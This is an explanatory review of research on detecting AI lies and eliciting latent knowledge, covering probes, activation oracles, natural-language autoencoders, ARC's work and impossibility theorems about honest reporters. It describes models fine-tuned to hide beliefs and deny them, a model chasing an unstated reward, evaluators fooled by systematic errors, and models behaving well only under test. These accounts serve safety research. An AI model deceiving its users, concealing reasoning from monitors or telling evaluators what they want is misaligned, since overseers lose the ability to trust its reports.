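Cooney and colleagues, of the UK's AI Security Institute, compared two ways of making a model lie. In the first test, they prompted it to lie. They took trivia questions with one correct answer and kept those the model answered correctly under a neutral prompt. They then added prompts that encouraged either honesty or lying, for example through pressure or role-play. Each test had about 5,000 replies, drawn from 64 honesty prompts and 64 lying prompts.

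For the second test, Cooney and colleagues trained the lies into the model. They described a hidden behaviour in a prompt and recorded how a model acted with that prompt. GPT-5.5 lightly edited the transcripts, and the researchers then fine-tuned the model on them with the prompt removed. One of the 13 resulting models treats its user as a woman but denies knowing the user's gender. When it translates "I went to the bakery" into French, it uses the feminine form of the verb, and its written reasoning gives the user's gender as the reason. When asked directly about the user's gender, it says it has no information.

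Three detectors examined activations or the probabilities of the model's answers. The figures are median balanced accuracies.

| Detector | How it works | Lies on instruction | Trained lies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo probe, after Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues | Averages a probe's output over the words of the reply | 0.85 | 0.52 |
| Did-You-Lie probe, new in this work | Asks the model whether it lied and probes the activations at its yes or no | 0.81 | 0.65 |
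| Unrelated questions | Asks 50 irrelevant yes-or-no questions and looks for a telling pattern in the answers | 0.85 | 0.50 |

Part of the drop comes from the cut-off, which Cooney and colleagues set so that the detector would flag 1 percent of ordinary chat replies. On trained lies, the Apollo probe still had an AUROC of 0.75, so it tended to rank lies above honest replies, but with a cut-off chosen in advance it classified them little better than chance. Someone auditing a new model would also have to choose a cut-off without knowing which replies were lies.

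The probes also failed for different reasons. Cooney and colleagues used the original prompt, without extra training, to make ordinary models lie about the user's gender. The Apollo probe and the unrelated questions did about as badly as before, so this kind of lie was unfamiliar enough to make them fail even without fine-tuning. The Did-You-Lie probe scored 0.85, which suggests that fine-tuning caused its later drop.

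A fourth detector did much better on trained lies, with a balanced accuracy of 0.82. It was another language model, GPT-5.5 Pro, which read the suspect model's written reasoning as well as its reply. This detector had an advantage, because Cooney and colleagues had kept only transcripts in which the reasoning clearly showed the hidden belief.

They selected transcripts this way because a model may not hold the belief it is supposed to be lying about. If it doesn't, a detector that finds no lie may be right, but the benchmark will count it as wrong. In a survey of seven existing families of models trained to hide something, they found limited evidence that most of the models held the intended beliefs. An earlier model trained to assume a female user, for instance, assumed a male one 23 percent of the time in unfamiliar tasks. Their own gender models acted on the intended belief in 60 or 78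 percent of such tasks, depending on the base model.

Cooney and colleagues point out that this check is circular. To show that a model believes something other than what it says, an experimenter must already be able to detect the belief. The test set can therefore contain only lies that experimenters can detect in at least one setting. ELK requires a method for beliefs that might not show up in any setting the experimenters know how to check.

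#### Would more of the same help?

All four detectors tended to catch instructed lies more accurately in more capable models. Cooney and colleagues tested them on 31 open models, from 2 billion to about a trillion parameters. The rank correlation between a detector's accuracy and the model's score on a general index of ability ranged from 0.41 to 0.71, where 1 means the two orderings match perfectly. This counts against the worry that probes work only on weak models, but nobody knows whether the trend holds for trained lies.

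Tuning probes has helped less. Cooney and colleagues optimized the training data and the probe's design and settings, but their best single-layer probe reached a balanced accuracy of only 0.91 on GLM 5.1, even on instructed lies. They distinguish a "weak hope", that a lie detector could be one auditing tool among several, from a "strong hope", that it could support confident claims about what a model believes, such as an at least 95 percent chance that the model does not believe it has a certain goal. They consider the weak hope plausible and the strong one far out of reach. Their suggested remedies include training detectors on many different kinds of lying model, probing several layers together and rewarding a model for confessing. The first mostly requires more experiments, while the last would rely on the model's own reports instead of a probe.

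### Tools that answer in words

A probe gives one number for one property. In the past year, researchers have built tools that describe a model's activations in ordinary language. These tools are closer to the reporter ARC wanted.

Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, trained language models to answer questions about another model's activations. They run the target model on some text, take activations from a middle layer and add them to those of the oracle at placeholder positions in its prompt. The rest of the prompt is a question, such as "Is this statement true?" The oracle starts as a copy of the target model and learns from about a million examples of three kinds:

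- questions about hidden instructions that the target had received, such as what tone to adopt;
- yes-or-no questions about a text, including its sentiment and whether it was true;
- requests to predict the words just before or after the ones that produced the activations.

The last kind needs no labels, so researchers can make as many examples as they like from any text. Adding more kinds of data generally helped, and the full mixture gave the best results in ten of twelve combinations of model and test.

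Karvonen and colleagues tested the oracles on the secret-keeping models of Cywiński and colleagues, which the oracles had not encountered in training. The oracles guessed the secret word 21 percent of the time, compared with 4 percent for the best earlier method that looked inside the model. On the encoded instruction, the oracles scored 59 percent and the best such method scored 52. The oracles did worse on facts about invented people. After fine-tuning on biographies of these people, the open models could answer open-ended questions about them more than 80 percent of the time, but oracles reading the activations produced by a person's name got only about 14 percent right. Some of the knowledge may not have been in those activations.

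In each case, the experimenters had planted the answer and could check the oracle's response against it. Outside such tests, users need to know when to trust an oracle, and Karvonen and colleagues acknowledge that it often guesses wrong and was not trained to express doubt. *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles* (2026) reports that, in tests on safety tasks, about half of the oracles' free-text answers were too generic to check.

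Oracles also have the same problem as labelled probes. An oracle that learns to answer "Is this statement true?" is trained on statements that people could check. Its ability to answer in sentences doesn't show whether it has learned to report truth or accepted opinion.

#### Describing activations without labels

Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, avoid labelled answers for most of the training. They use two language models. A verbalizer V turns a list of activations, a, into a written description, and a reconstructor R turns the description back into activations. Training reduces the error

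‖a − R(V(a))‖²

which is the squared distance between the original activations and the reconstructed ones. If the description leaves out something important, the reconstruction should be worse. Both models first practise on written summaries of the text, because without this the verbalizer produces nonsense. The finished systems recovered 60 to 80 percent of the variation in the activations.

ARC's objection to similar contest entries was that a reporter could hide the useful information in its choice of words. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues looked for such a code by paraphrasing the descriptions, shuffling their points and translating them into French. Reconstruction became only slightly worse, so they found little sign of a hidden code in these models.

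ARC also worried that false claims could carry hidden information, and the evidence on this is less reassuring. The verbalizer made false statements about the text at a substantial rate, which did not fall during training. For example, it might name a king the text never mentioned when the text was about that king's dynasty. Removing false but related claims like this hurt the reconstruction more than removing unrelated false ones, so some false details carried information. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues advise users to rely on general themes and on claims that recur from word to word.

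The descriptions have already helped researchers diagnose real faults. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian. The descriptions suggested that the model was treating the user as a native Russian speaker, which led researchers to training data in which someone had translated the questions into English but not the answers. Researchers could check that explanation against the data.

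Beliefs are harder to check. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues wanted to know whether the model thought it was being tested when it didn't say so. They acknowledge that there is no ground truth for this, so they changed the situation in ways that should make the belief more or less likely. The verbalizer's descriptions mentioned testing more often in safety tests than in real use, and less often after the researchers made the tests more realistic. But the same changes would affect an outside reader's suspicions, so a verbalizer that described how the text would seem to a careful reader could produce the same pattern.

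In a more telling experiment, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues altered a model's activations. The user asked for an odd number, but under the system's instructions even numbers would earn a reward. The model nearly always gave an even number without mentioning the reward. The researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in the description of the activations, reconstructed the activations from both versions, and added the difference to the model's own activations. The model then gave odd numbers more often, and random changes had less effect. The description had therefore captured something that influenced the model's choice. However, anyone could read the reward rule in the prompt.

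#### From audits to monitoring

Anthropic used these descriptions when it audited Claude Opus 4.6 before release, and it also wants to monitor models through their activations. Lindsey (2026) explains in *Interpretability team priorities update* that developers may become less able to catch problems by reading a model's outputs and written reasoning, which makes it more urgent to improve, evaluate and deploy these monitors. Claude Mythos 5.2, for example, is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing down its reasoning. When a model does this, a judge that reads written reasoning, the most successful detector in Cooney and colleagues' tests, has less evidence to use.

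### Training the model to report

The honest persona of Dietz and colleagues also answers in words and earned its high score by finding something experimenters had planted. The way Dietz and colleagues made its training data is more directly relevant to the human simulator.

Dietz and colleagues gave a model each task under two sets of instructions. One set was neutral, and the other encouraged a fault, for example by telling the model to be kind about a user's essay. Claude Sonnet 4.5 then wrote the review that the persona was trained on. It saw both sets of instructions and both replies, so it knew more than an outsider who saw only one reply. They designed the data this way because a persona trained on reviews that an outsider could have written might learn only to imitate an outsider. The method resembles that of the vault operator who plans a trick and then labels the footage, and it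 has the same limit, because the reviewer must be able to understand the fault.

Training on some kinds of fault carried over to others. On Qwen3-14B, the persona's verdicts were 93.9 percent accurate on the topics used in training and 90.6 percent on topics left out. A linear probe scored 88.2 and 81.0 percent. The exception was made-up statistics, which the persona detected very poorly unless it had been trained on them. Dietz and colleagues suggest that a model may invent a figure without representing it as false. If so, better elicitation would not have helped, because there was no knowledge to elicit.

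*Evaluation-Conditioned Training* adds a note to each training example describing who will judge the answer and how reliable that judge is, without changing the model's structure. When the model is put into use, the note describes an ideal judge. The hope is that the model will learn how answers depend on the judge and then use what it knows to satisfy one who can't be fooled.

In the more relevant of two small experiments, a user proposed an answer to a one-digit sum, and Qwen2.5-7B had to say whether it was correct. The reward depended on the judge's suggestibility, s:

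| User's answer | Reward if the model accepts it | Reward if the model rejects it |
|---|---|---|
| Right | The larger of 1 and s | 0 |
| Wrong | s | 1 |

Training used values of s, the judge's suggestibility, between 0.5 and 1.5, and the test described a judge with an s of zero. Models trained with accurate notes accepted 21.6 percent of wrong answers on average, while those trained without notes accepted 47.9 percent. The results depended heavily on the random seed. Of nine runs that differed only in seed, three kept the original model's tendency to agree.

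The table also shows why this was an easy case. Whenever s was below 1, rejecting a wrong answer earned more than accepting it. Part of the training therefore gave the model accurate feedback about wrong sums, and the model had to keep rejecting them under a stricter judge. In ELK, no part of the training would give accurate feedback about the forged footage.

In the other experiment, Llama-3.1-8B learned only from slanted answers to political questions, written from progressive or conservative viewpoints, with or without a note stating the viewpoint. When asked for an unbiased answer, the models trained with notes were even-handed 64.8 percent of the time, and those trained without notes 49.8 percent. The original model, before this training, scored 82.0 percent. So the notes limited the damage from the slanted data, but they didn't elicit anything latent in the original model.

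For a question that nobody can check, "an ideal judge" is ambiguous. The model could take it to mean a judge who knows what the predictor knows, which would make the model a direct translator, or the best-informed person it can imagine, which would make it a more thorough human simulator. Both experiments had answers that such a person could recognize, so they can't show which meaning the model used.

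### Learning from easy questions and weak teachers

The most direct tests train a reporter on questions its trainers can check, then score it on questions they can't, using answers the experimenters have withheld. Mallen and colleagues ran one such test with their quirky models. The best probe, trained on easy questions, recovered 75 percent of the gap on hard ones.

Weak-to-strong generalization trains a model on poor labels instead of easy questions. A weak model, the teacher, stands in for human trainers and labels a set of questions, making some mistakes. A stronger model, the student, then learns from those labels. If the student only imitates its teacher, it will repeat the mistakes. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* reports that in 2023 a team that included Collin Burns found that students could correct some of their teachers' mistakes without access to the right answers. Students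 did even better after extra training on unlabelled material from the task. This suggests that the right answer was easier to learn when the student already had a clear concept of the task.

The students repeated some of the mistakes, and the kind of mistake matters. Suppose a teacher marks 1,000 sums and gets 100 of them wrong. If the errors are random, no simple rule predicts them, and a student that understands addition will probably learn "say whether the sum is right" and ignore the exceptions. But if all 100 errors are sums where a user insisted on a wrong answer and the teacher gave in, the rule "say whether the sum is right, unless the user insists" fits all 1,000 labels. This rule is only slightly more complicated, and training rewards the student for learning it.

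Human errors about the SmartVault would be of this second kind, because a human simulator predicts them along with the correct labels. Success with scattered errors is therefore weak evidence about ELK. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* makes a similar point about flattery, a systematic fault that ordinary feedback tends to reward, and proposes its notes about the judge as a remedy.

No experiment described here has shown that a probe can recover the truth when its labels contain people's systematic mistakes and the model also represents what those people believe. None has shown that a probe works on facts that nobody knows either, because every accuracy figure depends on an answer that someone planted, looked up or judged. Experimenters could come closer to testing this with facts that they know and their labellers don't. They would first have to establish that the model represents both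 the fact and the labellers' mistake, and Cooney and colleagues found it hard to verify even a single belief that they had trained into a model.

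## What has been proved impossible, and what does the proof leave open?

In June 2026, Friedl and colleagues proved that training a system on answers people can check can't guarantee that it will be honest when people can't check its answers. The proof depends on an assumption about which system training produces when several do equally well.

### A diagram of the weather

The proof uses causal influence diagrams. These are Bayes nets, like the ones in ARC's test cases, with two extra kinds of node: decisions, which an agent makes, and utilities, which represent its reward. An arrow from a variable to a decision means the agent can observe that variable before deciding, and an arrow from a variable to a utility means the reward depends on that variable.

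In the main example, an AI system reads a weather report that gives the temperature, rainfall and wind speed, and answers questions about the weather. The diagram has nodes for the three measurements, the question, the answer and the reward, and one for sunshine, which nobody measures. Arrows run from sunshine to the measurements, because sunshine affects them, and from the measurements to the answer, because the system reads the report. The developers can give a reward of 1 for stating the reported temperature correctly and 0 otherwise. But no arrow runs from sunshine to the reward, because the developers can't check an answer about sunshine. The system may still be able to infer from a warm, dry day that the sun was out.

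A change in circumstances replaces the probabilities at one or more nodes. For example, the temperature might average 10°C in the training reports and 20°C in reports from a hotter country, or the wind gauge might jam and always show "no wind". Friedl and colleagues call an agent robustly capable if it earns the highest possible expected reward under every such change. If the developers check answers against a second weather station, a robustly capable agent that learned about the jam would ignore the gauge and estimate the wind from the other measurements. Robust capability is an idealization, since no real system adapts perfectly to everything.

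### Truthful answers and honest ones

An answer is truthful if it matches the facts, and honest if it is the most probable answer according to the agent's own model of the world, given what the agent observes. If a football referee relies on linesmen who are right 99 percent of the time, some of the referee's decisions will be honest but wrong. A referee who mistakenly believes the linesmen have taken bribes, and so overrules a correct call, also makes an honest but wrong decision.

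Friedl and colleagues prove that honest and truthful answers coincide if the agent is capable enough and its observations settle the question. They rely on an earlier theorem by Richens and Everitt, also co-authors of this paper, that a sufficiently capable agent must have learned a nearly accurate causal model of its environment. The second condition is demanding because the observations must leave no doubt, so evidence that is right 99 percent of the time would not be enough.

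An agent that gets a reward for every true answer does best by giving its honest best guess. Developers who can check the answers can therefore reward honesty without knowing what the agent believes.

Economists have long known how to reward people for revealing private information. For instance, in a sealed-bid auction where the winner pays the second-highest bid, bidders do best by bidding what the object is worth to them. But the auctioneer has to hand over the object every time, whereas a solution to ELK has to produce a system that keeps answering honestly after training, when it gets no reward for doing so.

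### Two theorems about fallible evaluators

Developers often can't check the truth directly, so the reward depends on what an evaluator thinks is true. In another of the paper's examples, an AI system learns to judge whether code is correct, and a human engineer supplies the labels. An evaluation simulator is an agent that answers with whatever the evaluator would conclude. ARC calls this a human simulator, but the broader name allows for evaluators that aren't people.

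The first theorem is that if evaluators make learnable mistakes in training, every robustly capable agent is an evaluation simulator. A mistake is learnable if, given what the agent observes, the evaluator's most likely verdict differs from the most likely truth.

Occasional random mistakes by the engineer don't make a false answer optimal, because the engineer's most likely verdict on any program is still the right one. A systematic mistake does if the engineer makes it more than half the time. Suppose, for example, that the engineer misses one kind of timing bug 70 percent of the time. An agent that notices this bug earns 0.7 on average by calling the code correct and 0.3 by calling it incorrect, so an optimal agent gives the false answer. If the engineer missed the bug 40 percent of the time, the honest answer would earn 0.6 on average and would be the better policy.

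The second theorem covers an evaluator who makes no mistakes in training but would make some elsewhere. The proof, applied to the code example, is as follows.

1. The engineer judges every program in the training set correctly.
2. An agent could have either of two goals, to give the correct verdict or to give the engineer's verdict. On the training set, the same answers achieve both.
3. Consider an agent that pursues the engineer's verdict with perfect skill in every situation. It earns the highest possible reward in training.
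4. If the training procedure might produce any agent that earns the highest reward, it might produce this one.
5. Someone later submits a program with a flaw too subtle for the engineer to find. The agent recognizes the flaw and calls the program correct.

Friedl and colleagues call it goal misgeneralization when an agent keeps its skills in a new situation but uses them for the wrong goal. The argument still holds if we add more programs that the engineer can judge, as long as the engineer would still be wrong in at least one situation.

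### How much depends on step 4

Step 4 contains the crucial assumption that training is indifferent between all robustly capable agents. Friedl and colleagues call a training strategy indifferent between two agents if, as far as the developers know, it could produce either. If we grant this assumption, the conclusion follows almost immediately.

The paper's abstract makes the broader claim that no strategy that trains on feedback and depends only on the agent's behaviour is certain to produce an honest agent. But developers could reward behaviour alone and still get honest agents every time, if gradient descent happened to find honest agents more easily than simulators. The paper's conclusion more carefully limits the claim to indifferent strategies.

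The theorem therefore does not apply to ARC's penalties on complexity or computation time, which are meant to make training select one of two reporters that give the same answers. ARC's own counterexamples are the argument against these penalties.

Methods that use a model's internals may also fall outside the proof, and Friedl and colleagues suggest interpretability as a source of feedback. But a probe that only supplied more labels would be another fallible evaluator, and an agent could learn to give the same labels as the probe. The assumption of indifference fails only if the internal evidence helps developers choose between agents that give the same answers in training.

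The theorem establishes that training may produce a simulator, but it also leaves open how likely that is. The probability could be one in two or one in a billion. Either is enough to reject a method by ARC's worst-case standard, but Burns's standard depends on the probability.

Because indifference depends on what developers know, the theorem might stop applying even if they don't change their training. If they established, by theory or by experiment, that their usual procedure reliably produces honest agents, the procedure would no longer be indifferent.

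### A design that tries to separate the two

About a month later, *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) set out a safety argument for a system called Scientist AI. Ward co-authored both papers. Friedl and colleagues say their results also apply to systems like Scientist AI, but that is true only if the system's training is indifferent, which its designers hope to avoid.

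The design separates facts from reports of what people said. Direct measurements, proofs and program outputs enter the training data as facts. Almost everything else enters as a record such as "the guard wrote that the diamond is on the pedestal". To explain that record, the system has to treat "the diamond is on the pedestal" as a hypothesis with its own probability. Users can then ask about the hypothesis itself, rather than what someone would say about it.

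Bengio and colleagues expect the system to favour factual explanations because a single fact can explain what many different sources say, but they note that this premise needs empirical validation. A widely shared misconception could also explain what many sources say, so the premise is most doubtful where people are systematically wrong.

They also require a training objective that is minimized only by the probabilities that ideal reasoning would give from the system's starting assumptions and its data. A simulator would then have a higher loss than an honest predictor, and the impossibility theorem would not apply. But finding such an objective is a large part of the ELK problem. Bengio and colleagues state what converting ordinary text into records must achieve, but they don't give a finished algorithm for it.

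Their main theorem limits the probability of a dangerous predictor instead of ruling one out:

probability of a dangerous predictor ≤ C × R

Here R is the largest share of predictors that are dangerous at any level of loss before training, and C is the largest factor by which training can multiply that share. If R were one in a billion and C were 1,000, the probability of getting a dangerous predictor would be at most one in a million. Bengio and colleagues argue that R is small because the harms they consider require many coordinated errors, and that C is small because training never rewards a predictor for the effects of its answers. A human simulator is a difficult case for this argument because its errors all come from one rule, "say what people would believe", so they are coordinated even though nothing aimed at harm.

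They concede that the design does not fully resolve ELK, because a predictor might have beliefs in a form it can't express in language. They argue that their safety guarantee doesn't need a full solution.

### A stronger claim without a proof

In 2022, Alex Flint and co-authors had looked for a different impossibility result. In *implications of automated ontology identification*, they supposed that someone had solved ELK and asked whether anything absurd would follow. They assumed that the solution came with two guarantees:

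- **Safety.** The reporter never says yes when the answer is no, although it may say no when the answer is yes.
- **Generalization.** After training only on cases that people can judge, the reporter says yes in at least one case outside that set.

Developers could extend the second guarantee by applying it repeatedly. Each time, they would add the newly confirmed cases to the training data, train another predictor, and find a reporter for it. The collection of reporters outputs yes whenever any one of them does, and since no reporter ever outputs yes wrongly, neither does the collection. If developers can always find a predictor whose computations support another step, the process can stop only when it covers every case. Flint and co-authors did not show that it would ever cover them all.

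They found this result suspicious because people adjust their concepts in unfamiliar situations in ways that depend on their goals. One of them describes a paragliding event whose organizers distinguished between licensed and unlicensed pilots. Then a very experienced pilot arrived from another country without a local licence. The organizers could have classified the pilot in several reasonable ways and chose one that suited their purposes.

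The discussion of the post includes a stranger example, in which a surgical robot turns a dog into its own mirror image, down to the molecules. The dog's organs all look healthy, but it starves because it can't digest any food on Earth. A mirror-image diamond, by contrast, is as good as the original. A reporter would apparently have to know what people value to extend "healthy" and "diamond" correctly, or to know when to stop extending them, but its training data contained only answers to factual questions. Flint and co-authors concluded that no method could meet both guarantees using such data, but acknowledged that they had not proved it.

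One reader objected that a reporter can keep improving without ever covering every case. For example, a system that classifies Hungarian essays could learn in each round to ignore one more blank space at the end, so it would handle new cases every time but never a harder essay. Flint and co-authors agreed that they might need a stronger guarantee, such as solving a fixed share of the remaining cases. Other readers objected that no reporter can be completely certain. The reply was that several reporters using different sensors could together be more reliable than any one of them, but only if they don't all make the same mistakes.

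A further objection was that ELK doesn't require answers to unclear questions. A reporter could output "ambiguous", and a planner could avoid plans that led to that answer. Flint and co-authors replied that recognizing an ambiguous case may require knowledge of human values, since moving a dog is harmless and reflecting it is not. This is a real difficulty in borderline cases, but it is less clear that it matters for the forged footage, where the diamond is gone by anyone's definition.

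One reader proposed a simpler way to prove impossibility, by describing two settings that have the same easy answers but different correct answers to some hard question. Friedl and colleagues' second theorem has much the same structure. Flint and co-authors had already objected that this kind of argument would also rule out ordinary machine learning. A classifier trained on labelled pictures of cats and dogs could have learned another distinction that fits the same pictures, but in practice it usually learns the intended one.

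The 2026 theorem still holds, but the objection limits what it implies about real systems. The underlying lemma covers any two goals that training cannot distinguish, including goals that training would almost never produce. ELK is harder than telling cats from dogs only if training is reasonably likely to find the human simulator, and the theorem gives no evidence about how likely that is.

### What the formal version adds

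Christiano and colleagues had already argued informally in 2021 that mistaken labels favour the human simulator and that flawless labels favour neither reporter. They also wrote that using information beyond a reporter's behaviour "seems necessary".

Friedl and colleagues refine the first point by specifying that mistakes favour the simulator only if the agent can predict them. They also extend the argument to non-human evaluators and identify indifference as the assumption that a successful method would have to break.

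Friedl and colleagues' proof also sets aside ontology mismatch, which the 2021 report tentatively counted as one of two key difficulties in ELK. They assume that the agent's model has the same variables as the real environment, and that every question refers unambiguously to one of them. The simulator problem remains under these favourable conditions, so matching an AI system's concepts to human ones would not be enough to solve ELK. The theorem also doesn't help with the matching. If a system's model has nothing that corresponds to "diamond", they do not know what it would mean for the system to answer honestly about one.

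ARC had hoped to make significant progress by the end of 2022, either towards a solution or towards a clear sense of why the problem is hard. The theorem is progress of the second kind, and it came from work on paper because experiments could not have established a claim about every indifferent strategy. But Friedl and colleagues offer no solution, and the theorem describes no new way to train or read a model. It shows that more correct labels cannot provide a guarantee by themselves, but it does not identify anything that would make training favor the direct translator.

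## What has ARC's theoretical work produced since 2021?

In 2021 ARC expected to make significant progress on ELK by the end of 2022. Christiano gave a 50 percent chance that a worst-case solution exists and a 25 percent chance of a major advance within a year. ARC still has not found a worst-case solution. It now works on the more general question of how to explain what a neural network does, and its main results so far concern simple versions of that question.

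### A contest with 197 entries

ARC began by asking outsiders for training strategies. Its contest in January and February 2022 drew 197 proposals. ARC awarded 32 prizes of $5,000 to $20,000 and 24 honorable mentions of $1,000, totaling $274,000. According to ARC's *ELK First Round Contest Winners*, the early entries included 30 distinct proposals from 25 people, eight of whom won a total of $70,000.

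A prize did not mean that a strategy worked. ARC had a counterexample to each kind of idea that recurred, such as adding sensors, penalizing sudden changes in a reporter's answers, and rewarding answers that help a second AI system. The contest got harder as it went on because ARC kept adding counterexamples that new entries had to address. One participant, ineligible for a prize, spent 20 to 30 hours on proposals that would have earned $15,000, but did not consider them substantive progress on alignment.

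None of the nearly 200 entries solved the problem, which is some evidence that the people proposing solutions lacked ideas rather than effort. It is weaker evidence about what years of work might find, because a contest of a few weeks mostly attracts quick ideas.

### From reporters to explanations

Most of the 2021 strategies tried to shape a reporter without first understanding the predictor. ARC then considered finding an explanation of the predictor's behaviour and using it to tell a real diamond from a forgery. The explanation could be as long as the network itself, and people would not have to understand it, provided an algorithm could use it.

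A proof would be the most reliable kind of explanation, but nobody can prove much about what a large network does. ARC therefore looks for heuristic arguments, which give a numerical estimate without a proof that it is right. These arguments start by presuming independence and improve whenever someone points out a connection. Mathematicians have long used them, for example to estimate how often n and n + 2 are both prime. Near one million, about 1 number in 14 is prime, so if the two were independent, both would be prime for about 1 value of n in 190. But if n is a prime near one million, it is odd, so n + 2 is odd too and more likely to be prime. Correcting for this, and for similar connections involving division by 3, 5 and so on, changes the estimate to about 1 in 145.

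In 2022, ARC's paper *Formalizing the presumption of independence* posed the problem of finding general rules for arguments of this kind. ARC called this an open problem "currently central to our approach" to ELK. It remains open, and by early 2025 ARC had set aside the most general version to work on questions more closely related to neural networks.

The approach also relies on ARC's no-coincidence principle, the idea that if something would be extremely unlikely to happen by chance, there is a structural reason for it. Michael Winer of ARC gives the example of a reversible circuit, which rearranges the possible strings of N bits. A large circuit with randomly chosen parts should be about as likely to produce one rearrangement as any other. With three bits, there are eight strings and 40,320 ways to rearrange them, so the chance that the circuit leaves every string unchanged is about 1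 in 40,320. With ten bits, the chance is about one in a number with more than 2,600 digits. If a ten-bit circuit did leave every string unchanged, it would be reasonable to look for an explanation, such as the second half of the circuit undoing the first. ARC likewise expects that if a neural network answers correctly far more often than chance, something in its weights must explain its success.

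### Anomaly detection in the vault

Mechanistic anomaly detection was one of ARC's two main ideas for using explanations to solve ELK. In the SmartVault, it would work roughly as follows.

1. Developers collect plans they understand, in which the diamond stayed in place and the camera showed it.
2. An algorithm finds an explanation of why the predictor forecasts footage of a diamond for these plans. In human terms, the explanation might be that the predictor represents a diamond on the pedestal and works out how it will look to the camera.
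3. The predictor forecasts the same footage for a new plan that nobody understands. The algorithm checks whether the old explanation also accounts for this forecast.
4. If it doesn't, perhaps because the forecast depends on a photograph taped over the lens, the developers reject the plan.

The algorithm would not require training a reporter, so the choice between a direct translator and a human simulator would not arise. It also would not require matching the predictor's concepts to human ones, because it only compares one cause with another.

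However, a harmless new way of guarding the diamond might also change why the footage shows it, and a detector that rejected every such plan would be of little use. An explanation can also be too coarse. A former ARC researcher gave the example that the footage shows a diamond because the vault's AI system aims to make the cameras show one and is good at achieving its aims. This is true whether the system guards the diamond or forges the footage, so a detector that relied on it would miss the forgery. Yet explanations often have to refer to goals. Most people don't know where a shop's food comes from, but they expect to find it there because the staff are competent and it is their job to stock the shelves.

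Experimenters have built anomaly detectors, including the one that scored 0.95 on quirky models, but the theory is less developed. Winer wrote in June 2026 that nobody had turned the idea into a well-defined mathematical conjecture, let alone found serious evidence for one. Winer could not say how it would work and doubted that anyone else at ARC could. Many people there remain optimistic about the idea, but they have mostly set it aside while they work on why models perform well.

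### Competing with random sampling

ARC's other idea was to estimate how often a model would do something catastrophic. Suppose developers have a detector C that outputs 1 if a model's output is catastrophic and 0 if it isn't. They want to know

p = average of C(M(x))

where M(x) is the model's output on input x, and the average is over all the inputs the model might receive. They could then train the model to make p smaller. The obvious way to estimate p is to run the model on many random inputs and count the catastrophes, but this takes far too long if catastrophes are rare.

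ARC's *Competing with sampling* (2025) gives an example of how knowledge of a model's structure could help. Suppose that a catastrophe happens only when three conditions all hold, that each holds for one input in a million, and that they are independent. The probability of a catastrophe is then

10⁻⁶ × 10⁻⁶ × 10⁻⁶ = 10⁻¹⁸

Someone who knows about the three conditions can estimate how often each one holds and multiply the results, rather than having to wait for a catastrophe to occur. The last column assumes a computer that runs the model a million times per second.

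| What the developers know | Runs needed, roughly | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Only whether each output is catastrophic | 10¹⁸ | 32,000 years |
| That three independent conditions must hold | 3 × 10⁶ | 3 seconds |

The shorter method is reliable only if the three conditions are independent. If they always occurred together, the true probability would be one in a million, a trillion times higher than the estimate.

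Since 2025, ARC has organized its work around a conjecture called the matching sampling principle. It states that for every kind of network there is an algorithm that estimates the network's average output at least as well as sampling does, if someone gives it a suitable explanation of the network. More exactly, compare the algorithm with running the network on k random inputs and averaging the results. The algorithm may take at most a fixed multiple of the time that these runs take, and it must satisfy

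(estimate − true average)² ≤ V / k

where V is the variance of the network's output. The right-hand side is the squared error to expect from sampling. The explanation can't be much longer than the list of the network's weights.

An explanation could meet these conditions just by stating the average. ARC's full version prevents this by giving the network a second input, chosen at random, and asking for the average output given that input. The explanation is too short to list the answers for every possible second input, so it has to describe something about how the network works.

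The algorithm must also be mechanistic, which ARC has not formally defined. The main rule is that it may not assume that outputs it hasn't computed resemble those it has. Suppose a network takes 100-bit inputs, and a simple analysis suggests that its average output is 0. The algorithm tries 100 inputs and gets 1 every time. Sampling would estimate the average as 1, but a mechanistic algorithm would estimate it as 100/2¹⁰⁰, which is almost exactly 0, because it has checked only 100 of the 2¹⁰⁰ inputs. If the network does always output 1, ARC expects that a short explanation exists, and the algorithm should change its estimate only when it receives that explanation.

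This makes sense for a system that can recognize a test. Such a system might behave well on every input that developers try and badly on others, so its good behaviour in tests is poor evidence of how it will behave elsewhere.

A more precise estimate of how often the detector raises the alarm would not by itself expose forged footage, because a detector that judges plans by their video will pass a perfect forgery. ARC acknowledges that a clever model could fool the detector and treats this as a separate problem. The connection to ELK is less direct. Christiano argues in *Returning to ARC* that someone who knew why a model's predictions were accurate in training could work out when they would stop being accurate. A similar explanation of a reporter's accuracy should show whether its answers were right because it read the predictor's model of the world or because the people it imitated happened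 to be right.

### Networks with random weights

ARC has made the most progress on untrained networks. In *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026) studied multilayer perceptrons (MLPs) with random weights. In these simple networks, each neuron outputs a weighted sum of the previous layer's activations, or zero if that sum is negative. The task is to estimate the average output over inputs that follow a bell curve, without running the network.

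A single neuron shows how this is possible. Suppose it adds 0.6 times one input to 0.8 times another, and the inputs are independent and each follow a bell curve with a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. The sum also follows a bell curve with a mean of 0, and its variance is 0.6² + 0.8² = 1. The neuron replaces negative sums with zero, so its average output is 1/√(2π), or about 0.40.

The next layer is harder because its inputs are never negative and so no longer follow a bell curve. Each neuron in a wide network adds up many of these inputs, so the sums nearly follow a bell curve, with small deviations. Wu and colleagues track these deviations with cumulants, a series of statistics that starts with means, variances and covariances, then measures asymmetry and relationships among three or more neurons. They calculate each layer's cumulants from the previous layer's. Keeping more cumulants improves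 the estimate but takes more computation.

In theory, for networks with a fixed number of layers and n neurons per layer, the best version of the method needs about 1/n as much computation as sampling to reach the same accuracy, provided that n is large and the required error is small enough. ARC's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* tests it on networks with four hidden layers of 256 neurons each. The method beat sampling across a ten-million-fold range of computing budgets and sometimes needed less than a hundredth as many arithmetic operations. It often took longer to run, though, because ARC had not seriously tried to optimize it for speed.

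The results for rare events matter most for safety. With the computation needed for N samples, the method could sometimes estimate a probability of 1 in 100N to within 30 percent. N samples would usually miss an event that rare.

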